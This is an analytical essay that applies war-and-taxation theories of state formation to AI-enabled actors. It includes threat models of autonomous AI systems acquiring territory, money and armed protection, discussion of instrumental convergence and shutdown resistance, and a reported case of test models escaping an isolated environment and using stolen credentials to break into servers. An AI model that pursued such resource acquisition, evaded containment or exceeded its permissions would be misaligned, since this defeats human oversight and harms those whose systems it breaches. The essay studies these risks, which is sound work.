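# State Formation Theory and the Territorial Power of AI-Enabled Actors

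## The theory that war and taxation built modern states

State formation is the process by which rulers gain lasting authority over a territory and its people. The best-known account of how it happened in Europe is the bellicist theory (from the Latin word for war), which holds that preparing for, fighting and paying for war built the modern state. To beat their rivals, rulers needed soldiers, food and money, which most of their subjects did not want to give up. The offices that rulers set up to obtain them anyway outlasted the wars and grew into treasuries, courts and civil services.

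The theory centres on what political scientists call the extraction–coercion cycle, in which force secures revenue and revenue pays for more force. A ruler who repeats this cycle often enough gains state capacity, meaning the ability to enforce rules, collect taxes and deliver services across a territory. Scholars developed the theory to explain how kings and princes built states. It can now also help assess whether governments, companies and armed groups that use AI for work once done by soldiers and clerks could win territory and fund themselves from it.

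### What counts as a state

The standard definition of a state comes from *Politics as a Vocation*, a lecture by the German sociologist Max Weber (1919). It defines a state as a group of people who successfully claim a "monopoly of the legitimate use of physical force" in a particular territory. Other people, such as private guards, may use force only as far as the state permits.

Weber also sketched how such a monopoly came about. Kings had once shared power with nobles who owned their own means of fighting, judging and collecting money. The modern state began when a single monarch took those means away, much as capitalist firms took over from independent craftsmen. Eventually officials and soldiers worked with equipment that belonged to the state. The monarch still needed a staff that would obey, and Weber thought they obeyed mainly because they wanted pay and social honour and feared losing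 them.

Charles Tilly, the American sociologist who gave the theory its modern form, was less interested in legitimacy. *War Making and State Making as Organized Crime* (Tilly, 1985) defines national states as relatively centralised organisations with specialised parts, whose officials more or less successfully claim control of the main concentrated means of violence within the population of a large, continuous territory. Tilly took his view of legitimacy from the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe, who held that an authority is legitimate to the extent that other authorities are likely to back its decisions. On this view, the assent of the governed matters little. A warlord who holds a province becomes its legitimate ruler when neighbouring rulers start treating the warlord's orders as valid, which they are more likely to do if the warlord has many soldiers.

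Modern states also have fixed borders, which Spruyt (2007) treats as a separate feature in *War, Trade, and State Formation*. The distinction is useful because European states, judged by territory alone, existed several centuries before they had high-capacity administrations. A ruler can hold recognised territory for a very long time without governing most of it.

### Why war became expensive

Otto Hintze, a German historian of Weber's generation, studied how war affected the way countries were governed. In Spruyt's summary of his argument, frequent and intense war pushed rulers towards standing armies, which they could also use against their own populations. A navy is much less useful for this. Britain could rely on its navy for defence, so its rulers had to get consent for heavy taxes. Prussia's rulers and landowners used an army raised against Sweden, Austria and Russia to hold down their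 peasants as well.

Tilly summarized this tradition in 1975 as "war made the state and the state made war". He was more careful in the surrounding passage. Schenoni points out in *Bringing War Back In* that Tilly there called preparation for war the great state-building activity and added that success in war mattered in its own right.

None of this explains why war had such effects in Europe after about 1400, when people had been fighting for millennia. The usual answer is that war became more expensive. A medieval king fought with mounted knights who owed him service, typically forty days a year. By some calculations, equipping one knight took the labour of roughly 500 commoners, but the king did not have to pay for this himself. Then massed infantry at Courtrai and English longbowmen at Agincourt beat heavy cavalry. Each foot soldier was cheap, but a ruler needed far more of them and had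 to pay them wages. Siege guns followed, and then a new and very expensive style of fortress built to withstand them. In Spruyt's reading, these changes pushed rulers to centralise administration and revenue.

Tilly was wary of attributing too much to guns. Infantry and artillery sieges of fortified cities became normal practice only in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries, and new fortresses quickly offset much of the guns' advantage. He still held that princes' pursuit of larger, more permanent and costlier forces after 1400 made their budgets, taxes and staffs grow spectacularly.

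### Four uses of force

Tilly's 1985 essay is built on a comparison between governments and organised crime. A racketeer creates a threat and then charges people for reducing it. Tilly argued that governments do much the same when they provoke wars, or when their own soldiers and tax collectors are the main danger to their subjects' livelihoods. He was building on the work of the economic historian Frederic Lane, who treated government as a seller of protection. The comparison is fairly literal for early modern Europe. Kings commissioned privateers and hired former bandits to raid their enemies, and demobilised troops went back to banditry. Great lords kept private armies that a king needed in wartime and feared the rest of the time. England's Tudor monarchs disbanded those armies and razed the lords' fortresses. In France, Cardinal Richelieu began a similar campaign in the 1620s, but the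 crown took another half-century to gain a real monopoly of force.

Tilly distinguished four things that rulers did with organised force, each of which left its own kind of organisation behind.

| Activity | What rulers did | What it left behind |
|---|---|---|
| War making | Eliminated or neutralised rivals outside their territory | Armies, navies and supply services |
| State making | Eliminated or neutralised rivals inside their territory | Lasting means of surveillance and control |
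| Protection | Eliminated or neutralised the enemies of their clients | Courts and assemblies where the protected could claim their due |
| Extraction | Acquired the means to do the other three | Tax offices and accounting systems |

"State making" here means only the removal of armed rivals at home. The four activities reinforced one another. A ruler without such rivals could tax more easily, and so could afford to fight more.

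Tilly argued that, as a general rule, the costlier an activity was, other things being equal, the greater the "organizational residue" it left. His classic case is Brandenburg-Prussia, which had a small population but wanted an army to match those of much larger neighbours. It had to tax its people more heavily than they did, and this produced an immense bureaucracy. Land was expensive to tax because somebody had to reach every village, whereas trade could be taxed cheaply at a chokepoint. Denmark, which lay across the entrance to the Baltic, drew a large income from customs. Holland, which was rich and commercial, raised high taxes with a strikingly small fiscal staff.

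The rule does not measure a state's strength. Prussia had more officials per unit of revenue than Holland because its task was harder, and Holland was not weak for having fewer. Tax offices and police forces grew up where taxing and policing were hard, so an actor that used machines to make both easy might end up like Holland, with plenty of revenue and few officials. But Holland had a commercial economy and well-organised taxpayers to begin with, and an actor without them might end up with revenue and very little government.

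### From a won war to a tax office

Tilly described the European pattern "very, very generally", as an idealised sequence. It starts when a great lord fights so effectively that he comes to dominate a substantial territory. To fight on that scale, he has to take men, arms, food, lodging and transport, or the money to buy them, from the people he now rules. As his forces grow, it becomes easier for him to take more.

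A lord who regularly takes resources from a population comes into conflict with other powerful people who already do so. To succeed, he must destroy them, buy them off or bring them into his service, which is how war leads him to build a state. Regular collection also requires people to assess what each district owes, keep accounts, hear disputes and deal with those who refuse, so tax agencies, exchequers, courts and police forces appear. The army adds war industries, supply bureaucracies and, later, schools. The lord also makes alliances with particular classes, whose members lend money, supply expertise or keep the rest of the population obedient, and who expect protection from their own enemies in return.

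In this theory, the state was a by-product of rulers' efforts to check or overcome their competitors. It developed slowly because no early modern king could afford a staff large enough to reach ordinary subjects. Every European government before the French Revolution therefore ruled partly through local magnates, such as the Prussian Junkers or the English justices of the peace. A magnate who could collect the king's taxes was useful, but he could also lead a revolt. Governments eventually reduced their dependence on these men in two expensive ways, by extending their own officialdom down to the local community and by creating police forces that answered to the government rather than to local patrons.

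### Credit and the ratchet

Soldiers wanted their pay during the war, but taxes came in slowly, so rulers borrowed to cover the gap. Tilly faulted earlier economic accounts for neglecting how much this borrowing mattered.

The growth of the French royal debt shows the process over nearly two centuries. In September 1522, after losing Milan, Francis I borrowed 200,000 francs from the merchants of Paris to step up his war against the emperor Charles V. At 12.5 per cent, the loan cost the Crown 25,000 francs a year in interest. The city government administered it, and it became the first in a long series of bonds secured on the revenues of the capital. The national debt reached 300 million francs by 1595 and about 3 billion by the death of Louis XIV in 1715. The Crown had manipulated the currency more than once, so the debt is better measured against royal revenue, and by 1715 it equalled about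 eighteen years' worth. Even at 5 per cent, far below what Francis paid, interest on that debt would take nine-tenths of each year's revenue.

Credit let rulers fight larger wars than current taxes could fund, but to keep borrowing they needed regular taxes to pledge. The same wealthy families often lent to the Crown and contracted to collect its taxes. When the Crown stopped paying the Paris bonds, it helped turn the city's bourgeoisie against it in the Fronde, the civil wars of the mid-seventeenth century. Borrowing gave lenders leverage over the king, but it also gave him a reason to promote trade, since prosperous merchants had more to lend.

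Taxes raised for a war also tended to stay high after it ended. Economists call this the displacement or ratchet effect, in which public revenue and spending jump in wartime and then settle at a higher level than before. The English had once expected their kings to live off their own property and to levy taxes only for war. Thomas Cromwell's tax bills of 1534 and 1540, drafted for Henry VIII, levied such taxes for other purposes, although war still created most of the pressure for increases. During the Napoleonic Wars British taxes rose from 15 to 24 per cent of national income, almost three times the French level. Britain could do this partly because it relied on customs and excise, which cost much less to collect than land or poll taxes.

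Those two percentages show the rise in British taxes but not where they settled after 1815. The ratchet claim also requires that taxes not fall back after a war, and for that Tilly relied on the general observation that debt and taxes rarely receded. He warned at the start of the essay that it contains "few illustrations and no evidence worthy of the name". It is best read as a model whose parts others have to test.

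### What resistance won

Tilly argued that subjects' resistance shaped the states that emerged. Where ordinary people resisted vigorously, rulers made concessions such as guarantees of rights, representative institutions and courts of appeal, which limited what later rulers could do. Resistance worked best when part of the ruling class joined in. The gentry's mobilisation against Charles I changed English political institutions far more than any popular rebellion under the Tudors did.

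The mix of the four activities also affected who held political power. Where a ruler made war with relatively little taxing, protecting or policing at home, as in Spain, the military gained a larger and more independent place in politics. Where protection came first, as in Venice and Holland, the protected merchants tended to become the governing oligarchy. Bargaining is also part of the mechanism. On this account, European armies came under civilian control because the people who paid for them had extracted promises in exchange. A ruler who can get an army without needing anything from the population is not bound by such promises.

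### Coercion, capital and the mixture of the two

The 1985 essay makes Europe's states sound more alike than they were. In his 1990 book, *Coercion, Capital, and European States*, Tilly asked why so many kinds of state had flourished in Europe since AD 990, and why they eventually converged on variants of a single kind. His answer centered on the resources available to rulers for waging war.

In agricultural regions with few cities, rulers took men and supplies by compulsion and built large administrations to do it. Prussia and Russia are the usual examples of this coercion-intensive path. In regions full of towns and trade, rulers could hire soldiers with merchants' money, but had to strike deals with the merchants to get it. This capital-intensive path typically produced city-states. The third path, which Tilly called capitalized coercion, combined the two, and France followed something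 close to it. *Millennium of European State Formation*, a review of the book, describes these states as incorporating cities and using their capital productively rather than simply extracting it.

The mixed path won out because, once the leading powers fielded standing armies drawn from their own populations, a ruler needed a large countryside to recruit from and a commercial economy to pay for the army. Neither a rich city nor a poor empire had both. A post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva (2013) argues that reducing Tilly's theory to "more war, more state" misreads it. Tilly was explaining one historical trajectory, in which class structure and the availability of capital determined how war affected a given government. A war that wrecks a treasury is consistent with his theory, which would be undermined only if war in Europe had, on balance, weakened central authority over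 the period.

Spruyt finds a gap in the scheme. Rulers with rich cities may well have had to govern by consent, but that does not mean rulers without them had to govern by force. A king short of capital and surrounded by peasants could, in principle, have allied with the peasants against the landlords. Why eastern European rulers generally sided with the landlords needs a separate explanation.

### Mobilisation and selection

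War could have built states in two ways, mobilisation and selection, and many arguments about the theory come from confusing them. Mobilisation means that the threat of war forces rulers to raise armies and then to build the bureaucracies to support them. Selection means that war eliminates badly organised states, so the survivors are the capable ones even if no state has improved. Mobilisation can happen even if no state ever disappears, while selection requires that states disappear because they are badly organised.

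Schenoni thinks the second requirement fails. Research on who wins wars gives no reason to believe that the more capable state reliably does. Weak states often win, and if luck plays a large part, war is a poor way to weed out bad administrations. Schenoni adds that Weber and Hintze hardly mention selection and wrote instead about victory and what came after it. He builds on their work to propose a third effect, which he supports with evidence from nineteenth-century Latin America. Wartime institutions are provisional, and the politicians and officers who built them gain prestige and make them permanent if their country wins. If it loses, those people are disgraced and the institutions decay, even though the country survives.

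If Schenoni is right, even an actor that quickly raises an army and builds a tax system can't be sure they will last, because that depends on the outcome of a war, which nobody can predict with much confidence.

### Doubts from European history

Most criticism of the theory as applied to Europe concerns its timing and the alternatives to kings. Spruyt notes that some historians date the crucial innovations to Norman administration and thirteenth-century French royal practice, well before war became so expensive. He also asks why kings in particular prevailed. If subjects only wanted an efficient protector, any strong warlord would have been enough, yet the old dynasties were remarkably durable.

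Late medieval Europe also had forms of rule that lost out to territorial kingdoms: an empire that claimed authority over them, city-states, leagues of trading cities and loose confederations like the Swiss. If war had strongly favored efficient forms of rule, the less efficient of these should have vanished quickly, but many lasted for centuries. Spruyt observes that strong selection is rare even in biology, because odd designs survive in niches. He gives more weight to choice. Merchants wanted standard weights, reliable coinage and written law, and kings wanted the revenue that came with trade, so the two could make a deal. Rulers also copied whatever form of government their peers took seriously.

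The most pointed recent challenge to Tilly gives the medieval Church the role he gave to war. In *Tilly Goes to Church*, Grzymala-Busse (2023) notes that Europe stayed fragmented for far longer than his theory implies. Germany and Italy remained divided until the later nineteenth century, after three hundred years of warfare that should have consolidated them. She argues that popes deliberately caused much of this fragmentation. They feared encirclement by the Holy Roman Emperors, so they deposed rulers, preached crusades against them and paid others to fight them. While the emperors were busy in Italy, the German princes and cities took over their own territories. Elsewhere the Church helped kings build states. It had chanceries, accounting chambers, law courts and organised taxation from the eleventh century, and rulers on good terms with the pope could copy these institutions, often by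 employing the same clerics. England had a court system, taxation and local governance in the twelfth century.

To test the first claim, Grzymala-Busse divided western Christian Europe into squares of 100 by 100 kilometres, counted the state borders crossing each one between 1000 and 1800, and compared the counts with the number of papal wars, depositions and political crusades nearby. In the medieval period, squares near more papal conflict had more borders, even after she controlled for parliaments and cities. She found no sign that conflict among secular rulers reduced the number of borders in any period. This second result is weaker than it looks because of how she measures secular conflict. She counts papal conflict over rolling five-year periods, but for secular conflict she records only whether any fighting took place at a site in the previous 150 years, which makes it hard to detect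 how a particular war affected a particular border.

Cederman, Galano Toro and colleagues (2023), in *War Did Make States*, defend the theory by making that link directly. They matched 346 interstate wars between 1490 and 1790 to maps of European borders at five-year intervals, and recorded who gained land from whom and whether the two had just been fighting. For Europe as a whole they used an index of territorial concentration,

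$$C = \sum_i s_i^2$$

where $s_i$ is the share of Europe's land that state $i$ holds. The index gives the chance that two points picked at random lie in the same state. It rose from 0.09 in 1490 to 0.23 in 1790, which is like going from eleven states of equal size to a little over four. Over the same three centuries the plain number of states fell only from 263 to 215. This goes a long way towards reconciling the two camps. Hundreds of tiny German and Italian states survived, as Grzymala-Busse says, while a few great powers swallowed a growing share of the land.

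States gained much of their territory through war. Larger states expanded far faster in wartime than in peacetime, and a state that had already gained land by war was more likely to gain more, even when Cederman and colleagues compared each pair of states only with itself at other times. War accounted for most of Prussia's and Russia's growth, but France acquired somewhat more territory peacefully than by fighting, and much of the early Habsburg expansion came through marriage. The data did not support the strict version of selection. Across all years, large states disappeared more often than small ones, mainly because dynastic unions merged them, and small states were at greater risk only in wartime. Cederman and colleagues acknowledge that these findings are correlations in historical data, and they doubt that anyone could isolate the effect of war on the whole process more cleanly.

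Their reply also covers only half of the theory. Land is easier to measure than administration, and evidence that war enlarged states' territory does little to show whether war gave them tax offices. Grzymala-Busse's chronology seriously weakens the idea that early modern war created these administrative institutions, but it does less to weaken the claim that war made them grow. A king could borrow the design of a treasury from the Church in 1200, and his successors could still need three centuries of fighting to develop it enough to support a debt worth eighteen years of revenue.

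The territorial pattern also stops after the First World War. In a second atlas, which runs to 2003, the index stays above 0.3 through the nineteenth century, then falls after the multiethnic empires collapsed at the war's end. By the time the Soviet Union and Yugoslavia had broken up, it had fallen to 0.17, and Europe was about as fragmented as in the early seventeenth century. Cederman and colleagues point to nationalism and international norms against conquest as likely causes, and cite Russia's struggle to take territory in Ukraine after its 2022 invasion as a sign that both still make large conquests very hard.

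## Setting up the question: which actor, why land, and how fast

European rulers took centuries to go through the extraction–coercion cycle. An AI-enabled actor is a state, firm, faction or armed group whose power rests largely on AI, or an AI system acting on its own aims. It would start from a different position than those rulers did. Whether it could go through the cycle faster depends on what it already has, what it wants land for, and which of its costs AI would lower. The answers differ a good deal between a government, a company and an AI system.

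### Three kinds of actor

An existing state already has most of what the cycle produces: tax offices, an army, police, and neighbours who accept its borders. AI could help it govern districts it formally holds but barely administers. *A Shakeup Is Coming for the Nation-State*, a spring 2026 essay in the magazine The New Atlantis, predicts that governments in Europe, North America, Russia and parts of East Asia could consolidate their authority by replacing bureaucracy with AI systems and watching their populations far more closely. Such a state mainly lacks room to expand, because its neighbours have armies, may use the same software, and belong to an international order that treats conquest as illegitimate.

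A firm, a faction or an armed group has only some of these things. A large AI company has money, computing power and engineers, but no army, and its data centres stand on land that a government polices and taxes. A faction inside a state, such as a group of officers, can use weapons and offices that taxpayers have already paid for, as long as enough colleagues cooperate. An armed group has fighters who know the area, but it usually has to get chips and AI models from outsiders. All of them lack recognition, which is other states' acceptance that a government lawfully rules a territory.

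Firms have governed land before, generally with a state's permission. The British Empire gave the Hudson's Bay Company authority over vast territories in North America, where for much of the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries it raised militias, enforced laws and negotiated with indigenous peoples. *The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (2026) describes how oil companies in the twentieth century signed concession agreements that gave them exclusive rights to land in oil-producing countries, and how their control over that land challenged the host states' sovereignty. An AI company that wanted territory would more plausibly begin with a similar contract than with an invasion. It would then depend on the host government, which could later withdraw its consent.

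An AI system pursuing its own aims would start with the fewest resources. It can write software and plan, and people can copy it onto new machines. But it has no body or legal identity, its only money is what someone lets it use, and it runs on hardware and electricity that belong to others.

In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein, a philosopher at the University of Hong Kong, describes how AI systems might nevertheless come to govern. They could pool money through cryptocurrencies, punish uncooperative systems with cyberattacks, and pay for police forces to protect themselves from people and other AIs. Those forces could grow until they were able to resist a small state and collect taxes. Very large AI-run corporations might also come to rival states, or an AI side might win a civil war in a country with weak institutions. The police-force route closely resembles Tilly's account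 of kings, except that the first taxpayers would be other AI systems. Goldstein raises these possibilities to analyse the risk of war, and he gives no evidence that any of them has begun.

### What AI systems have actually done

There is no documented case of an AI system taking, holding or taxing land for its own aims. The nearest recorded event was a computer break-in that did not involve land. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (2026), OpenAI disclosed in July that an agent had reached the internet from a supposedly isolated environment, where the company was testing its models' hacking skills with some safeguards turned off. The models used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to get information they needed for a task.

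People had assigned the models that task but had not expected them to pursue it this way. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, pointed out that a company that needs to raise money also benefits from stories about dangerous models. Even if the account is accurate, breaking into a server to finish an assignment falls far short of governing a district.

Researchers call the broader danger loss of control. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses the standard definition, in which AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Published assessments find pieces of this and no complete example:

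- The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, published in February, concluded that current systems posed no immediate risk of it. Agents lost track of long tasks and could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers. But the same report noted that the length of task agents could handle had doubled about every seven months since 2019, so its judgement on long tasks was bound to age quickly, and it came out before the July disclosure.
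- *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from August, describes growing evidence about component capabilities, such as replication and resistance to shutdown, "rather than evidence that current systems can cause full loss of control".
- Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, graded 19 experimental studies and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". This is a grade for the evidence and not a probability. They rated autonomous replication only "speculative", because the two studies they had pointed in opposite directions. The systems in question date from mid-2025 or earlier.

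These assessments concern whether software could escape its operators and keep running. A system that did both would still need to get people or machines to collect taxes or guard roads for it.

### What the land would be for

A medieval lord wanted land because most wealth came from the people who farmed it, while an AI-enabled actor might want land for electricity. Kalra, Wang and Arciniegas Rueda (2025), in *Navigating the AI-Energy Nexus with Geopolitical Insight*, argue that the places that supply AI's power will influence where people develop, own and use it. Data centres also need buildings, cooling and network connections, and an actor that relied on drones or robots would need factories to replace lost machines. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* describes a qualitative model in which a country's standing in AI depends on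 equipment, buildings, utilities and supply chains as well as software.

Land could also serve as a sanctuary where no court can order a shutdown and no police force can carry one out. This would matter most to an AI system at odds with its owners. Uuk and colleagues describe the underlying argument, instrumental convergence, which holds that an agent with almost any goal has reason to acquire resources, preserve itself and resist interference, because these help it reach the goal. But a sanctuary with a known location is also a target. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance and think this would be relatively easy. Data centres spread across several friendly countries might therefore be safer from sabotage than one in a territory of its own.

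Renting land would meet most of these needs and cost less than conquering it. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) finds that energy supply, institutional governance and digital connections together shape where companies build data centers, and that the Middle East attracts AI projects with fiscal incentives and land that few others are competing for. An actor that can lease land on these terms has reason to fight for it only if it expects the landlord to overtax it, expropriate it or shut it down.

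The same finding creates a problem for anyone who does fight, because the territory that is easiest to seize tends to have a weak government, and weak governments usually provide poor electricity grids and fibre cables. The actor would have to build these itself before it got any use from the land.

An actor that wants land for its electricity also needs few people on it. If it seized a power station and a data centre, it might have little interest in taxing the surrounding villages. By Tilly's reasoning, it would then set up guards and fences but very little government.

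### Whether territory still matters

The essay in The New Atlantis argues that AI and drones may make power depend less on holding territory. Its main evidence is two attacks in June 2025. Ukraine hid drones in cargo trucks, drove them deep into Russia and struck bombers as far away as Siberia. Twelve days later, Israel launched explosive quadcopters from inside Iran against radars and missile sites, just before its main bombing campaign. The military theorist Carl von Clausewitz argued that an attack weakens as it pushes deeper into enemy country, which is how Russia's size helped to defeat Napoleon. The essay claims that distance no longer protects a state in this way, and that an enemy can cripple it without occupying any of its land.

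This evidence supports only the narrower claim that small forces can now do serious damage far behind a border. Neither raid moved a border, and both attackers were states with capable intelligence services. The essay concedes that the Ukrainian strike did not change the attrition at the front. It also predicts that chartered companies or warlords with drones will step in where governments fail, and both would hold land. A more defensible reading is that drones make territory harder to protect, for a newcomer as much as for the government it drove out.

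Goldstein raises a different doubt, which applies only to AI systems. They may not value physical territory much, and a conflict with them might be over access to crucial information or control of parts of the internet. That is possible, but the servers holding the information would still need a physical location.

### Giving AI systems a territory

Goldstein worries that this indifference to land would make a war between humans and AI systems harder to limit. His argument starts from the bargaining model of war, in which two sides dispute a pot of resources and fighting destroys part of it. If a side wins with probability $p$ and war destroys a share $d$, that side can expect

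$$p(1-d)$$

of the original pot from fighting. With an even chance of victory and a fifth of the pot destroyed, each side expects 0.4, so both would do better by splitting the pot in half. War happens anyway when the two sides disagree about who would win, or when neither trusts the other to keep a bargain.

Two sides at war can still restrain the fighting if both recognise the same limits, such as a coastline or the rule against using poison gas. The economist Thomas Schelling called these focal points. They tend to work when each side has something similar to lose. An AI side might have no civilians, cities or farmland that humans could spare in return for AI sparing theirs, and its data centres might be inside human cities, where attacking them would kill many people. Goldstein therefore suggests that humans could voluntarily create a physical state for AI systems, "such as Antarctica",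 so that any conflict would centre on its borders rather than spread everywhere.

The proposal depends on AI systems keeping something valuable inside those borders, since otherwise a threat to the territory would not restrain them. But more valuable land makes the bargain harder to sustain. Goldstein explains elsewhere in the paper that deals over strategic territory, such as the Golan Heights, are unstable because the side that gets the land grows stronger and can demand more later. A grant of energy-rich territory would strengthen AI systems in the same way.

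It would also bypass the process bellicist theory describes. The new AI state would pay nothing to take its land, and in Antarctica it would find no resident population to tax. Any institutions it developed would have to come from something other than the struggle to raise revenue for war.

### Lane's arithmetic

For an actor that does want populated land, the economics depend on whether force brings in more money than it costs. Tilly illustrates Frederic Lane's model with a prince who spends 50 million pounds holding off foreign enemies and keeping his subjects in line, and collects 75 million in taxes. He keeps the other 25 million, which Lane called tribute. The subjects may gain too. If a merchant pays 10 pounds for protection and foreign competitors must pay their own princes 15 for the same access to markets, he has a 5-pound advantage.

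What happens to the surplus depends on who owns the government. Lane expected a self-interested monarch to maximize tribute. If the managers were the owners, as in a military junta, they would keep costs high by paying themselves well and still charge their subjects a high price. Citizens with real control would want both costs and tribute to be low. An actor that replaced officials with software might save on salaries, but the software supplier could end up charging as much as the officials did.

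Tilly objected that Lane treated taxpayers as customers and blurred the cost of producing force in general with the cost of protecting anyone. The model also describes a prince at one moment and doesn't explain how fast his territory grows. We can ask about that growth if we separate the cost of taking a district, which an actor spends once to gain control, from the cost of holding it, which the actor spends each year to keep control.

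The extension below is an illustration with invented numbers. Suppose every district yields revenue $R$ and costs $H$ to hold each year, a new one costs $K$ to take, and the ruler spends the entire surplus on taking more. A ruler with $N$ districts has $N(R-H)$ to spend, which buys $N(R-H)/K$ new ones. The territory therefore grows each year by the fraction

$$g = \frac{R-H}{K}$$

and doubles in $\ln 2 / \ln(1+g)$ years. With Lane's 75 and 50, and a cost of taking of 100, growth is 25 per cent a year.

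| Case | Revenue | Cost of holding | Cost of taking | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 75 | 50 | 100 | 25% | 3.1 years |
| Cheaper to hold | 75 | 30 | 100 | 45% | 1.9 years |
| Cheaper to hold and to take | 75 | 30 | 50 | 90% | 1.1 years |
| The same, but new districts yield no surplus for two years | 75 | 30 | 50 | about 44% | 1.9 years |
| Cheaper to hold and to take, but revenue falls | 30 | 30 | 50 | 0% | never |

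Cutting the cost of holding a district has a large effect on the surplus because the surplus is the difference between two larger numbers, revenue and the cost of holding. With revenue of 75, cutting that cost by 40 per cent, from 50 to 30, raises the surplus by 80 per cent, from 25 to 45. A fall in revenue likewise reduces the surplus by a larger percentage. Once a district brings in no more than it costs to hold, the ruler cannot recover the cost of conquering it, however low, and if revenue falls further, each new district makes the ruler poorer.

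The two-year delay cancels the benefit of halving the cost of taking territory. The delay represents the time a ruler needs to find out who owns what, restore trade and get people to pay. The fourth row rests on the generous assumption that a new district covers its own holding costs from the start. If the ruler has to pay those costs for two years without revenue, the doubling time rises to about 2.7 years.

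Generally, the slowest step limits how much an actor can gain by speeding up the others. Suppose AI cut the cost of taking a district further, from 50 to 10. The territory would double in about five months if there were no delay, but with the delay it would take nearly a year. Costs that software doesn't reduce set a similar limit. If office work accounts for 10 of the original 50 spent on holding a district, software that did all of it for free would shorten the doubling time from 3.1 years to 2.3. Better software could not shorten it further unless it also replaced guards, repair crews or someone else on the payroll.

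If the New Atlantis argument is right, drones could slow an ambitious newcomer's growth even if they make districts cheaper to take. If drones halve the original cost of taking a district, from 100 to 50, but the threat of other people's drones raises the cost of holding it from 50 to 65, growth falls to 20 per cent, which is slower than before anyone had drones. A claim that AI makes conquest easier is therefore incomplete without an estimate of how AI changes the cost of holding territory.

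### What the formula leaves out

The formula's most serious omission is rivals. It assumes that an actor can acquire each district at a fixed price, but most districts belong to a government that will fight for them. Defenders can buy AI too, and neighbours who see one actor doubling its territory every year or two have a strong reason to ally against it.

The formula also leaves out revolt. If one district in ten breaks away each year, growth falls from 25 per cent to 15 per cent, and the doubling time rises from about three years to five. People can also resist without rebelling. Lane (1958), in *Economic Consequences of Organized Violence*, listed some of the ways: taxpayers in Roman Egypt fled into the desert, serfs ran away to towns, and smugglers worked the borders, so that a salt tax could be higher in the middle of a kingdom than at its edges. All of this lowers the revenue a ruler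 can count on, especially in newly taken districts near a frontier.

Costs may also rise with size. Tilly noted that protection cost more the farther a government tried to extend it, and gave the example of Portugal, which built a massive structure in a failed attempt to keep its merchants' competitors out of the Mediterranean spice trade. Suppose the cost of holding a district started at 50 and rose by 5 each time the territory doubled. After five doublings, the ruler would hold 32 times the original land but have no surplus left to spend on expansion.

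Technology can move this limit in either direction. Lane observed that in much of medieval Europe, governing more than one province brought disadvantages of scale, but by the seventeenth century a government could hardly keep even one province without an army strong enough to conquer a kingdom. AI might favour large territories by making distant officials easier to supervise, or small ones by giving every province a cheap means of defence, and we cannot tell which from the formula.

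Some of the omissions make growth look too slow. A ruler who can borrow, as Francis I did, does not have to wait for this year's surplus, and one who captures a working tax office may skip the two-year delay. But the assumption that the ruler reinvests everything makes growth look too fast, since real rulers also pay for palaces, pensions and the loyalty of their generals.

### A simulation of state formation

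Simulations can include some of the rivalry that the formula omits. In *MASS*, Liu and Xiong (2026) present a system that writes social science papers and generates data for them by having AI language models play the members of a society. In one case study, they tested whether conflict is necessary for states to form. Up to 200 agents lived on a 50-by-50 grid that represented a closed region from the Neolithic to the early dynasties. The agents could cooperate or fight over resources. They passed through stages with stone, bronze and iron weapons, and a parameter called $m$ rose with each stage. In models of this kind, a higher $m$ usually means that putting more resources into fighting does more to decide who wins.

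Leaders began to emerge among the agents when $m$ reached 0.86 and became stable above 0.97. An earlier theoretical model had put these thresholds at about 0.76 and 1.0. The agents spent around 23 per cent of their resources on conflict before they had any governance, and less than 10 per cent afterwards. Liu and Xiong take both results as support for the theory. The conflict result fits less well than they suggest, because the theory predicts that a society without a state will spend 30 to 45 per cent, and 23 is below that range.

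The bigger difficulty is that the rules left little room for another answer. They prohibited agents from imposing governance except by violence, and the software steered the agents towards the research topic. A simulation that excludes the main peaceful alternatives can't show that conflict is necessary, only how leaders might emerge from it.

It is also poor evidence about how AI systems would behave when acting for themselves. The agents were playing human tribes and drew on what a modern language model has learned from human writing. One of them, despite the prehistoric setting, set up a joint laboratory with a neighbour for research and development in smelting. The results are no guide to speed either. The designers made each turn three months long and the stone stage five turns long, so the simulated society went from stone to bronze weapons in fifteen months.

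## Small actors that gained territory quickly

The doubling times calculated from Lane's model rest on invented numbers, but in a few real cases a small force gained control of millions of people within a few years and lived off what those people produced. Spanish expeditions did this in Mexico and Peru, the English East India Company in Bengal, and the Islamic State in Iraq and Syria. All of them gained territory much faster than Tilly's kings, so they are a good test of whether an actor can go through the extraction–coercion cycle quickly.

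| | Mexico | Peru | Bengal | Iraq and Syria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Force at the start | About 500 Spaniards (1519) | 168 Spaniards (1532) | About 3,000 Company troops (1757) | Roughly 1,000 fighters at Mosul (2014) |
| Years taken | 2 | 1 to reach the capital, 40 for full control | 8 | About 1.5 |
| Population gained | Several million | Perhaps 10 million | About 30 million | Up to 8 million |
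| Who did the fighting | Mostly indigenous allies | Spaniards and Andean allies | Mostly Indian soldiers under European officers | Iraqis, Syrians and foreign volunteers |
| Revenue | Treasure, then tribute and labour | A ransom, then tribute, labour and silver | A captured treasury, then land tax | Looting, then taxes and oil |
| Administration taken over | City-states and their tribute | Local lords and the Inca labour draft | Mughal land tax and the landlords who collected it | Iraqi and Syrian public offices |
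| How control ended or changed | The Spanish Crown took over | The Spanish Crown took over | Parliament took charge in stages from 1773 | A coalition retook the land by 2019 |

The sixteenth-century population figures are rough, and historians' estimates for Peru vary especially widely.

### The argument from the conquistadors

Daniel Kokotajlo compared these conquests with AI in a 2020 essay for the research group AI Impacts. He was arguing against a simple model of takeover, which he described in a talk the same year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*. In that model, an AI system starts in a laboratory with very little money, so it would need godlike intelligence or technology to become stronger than the rest of the world combined.

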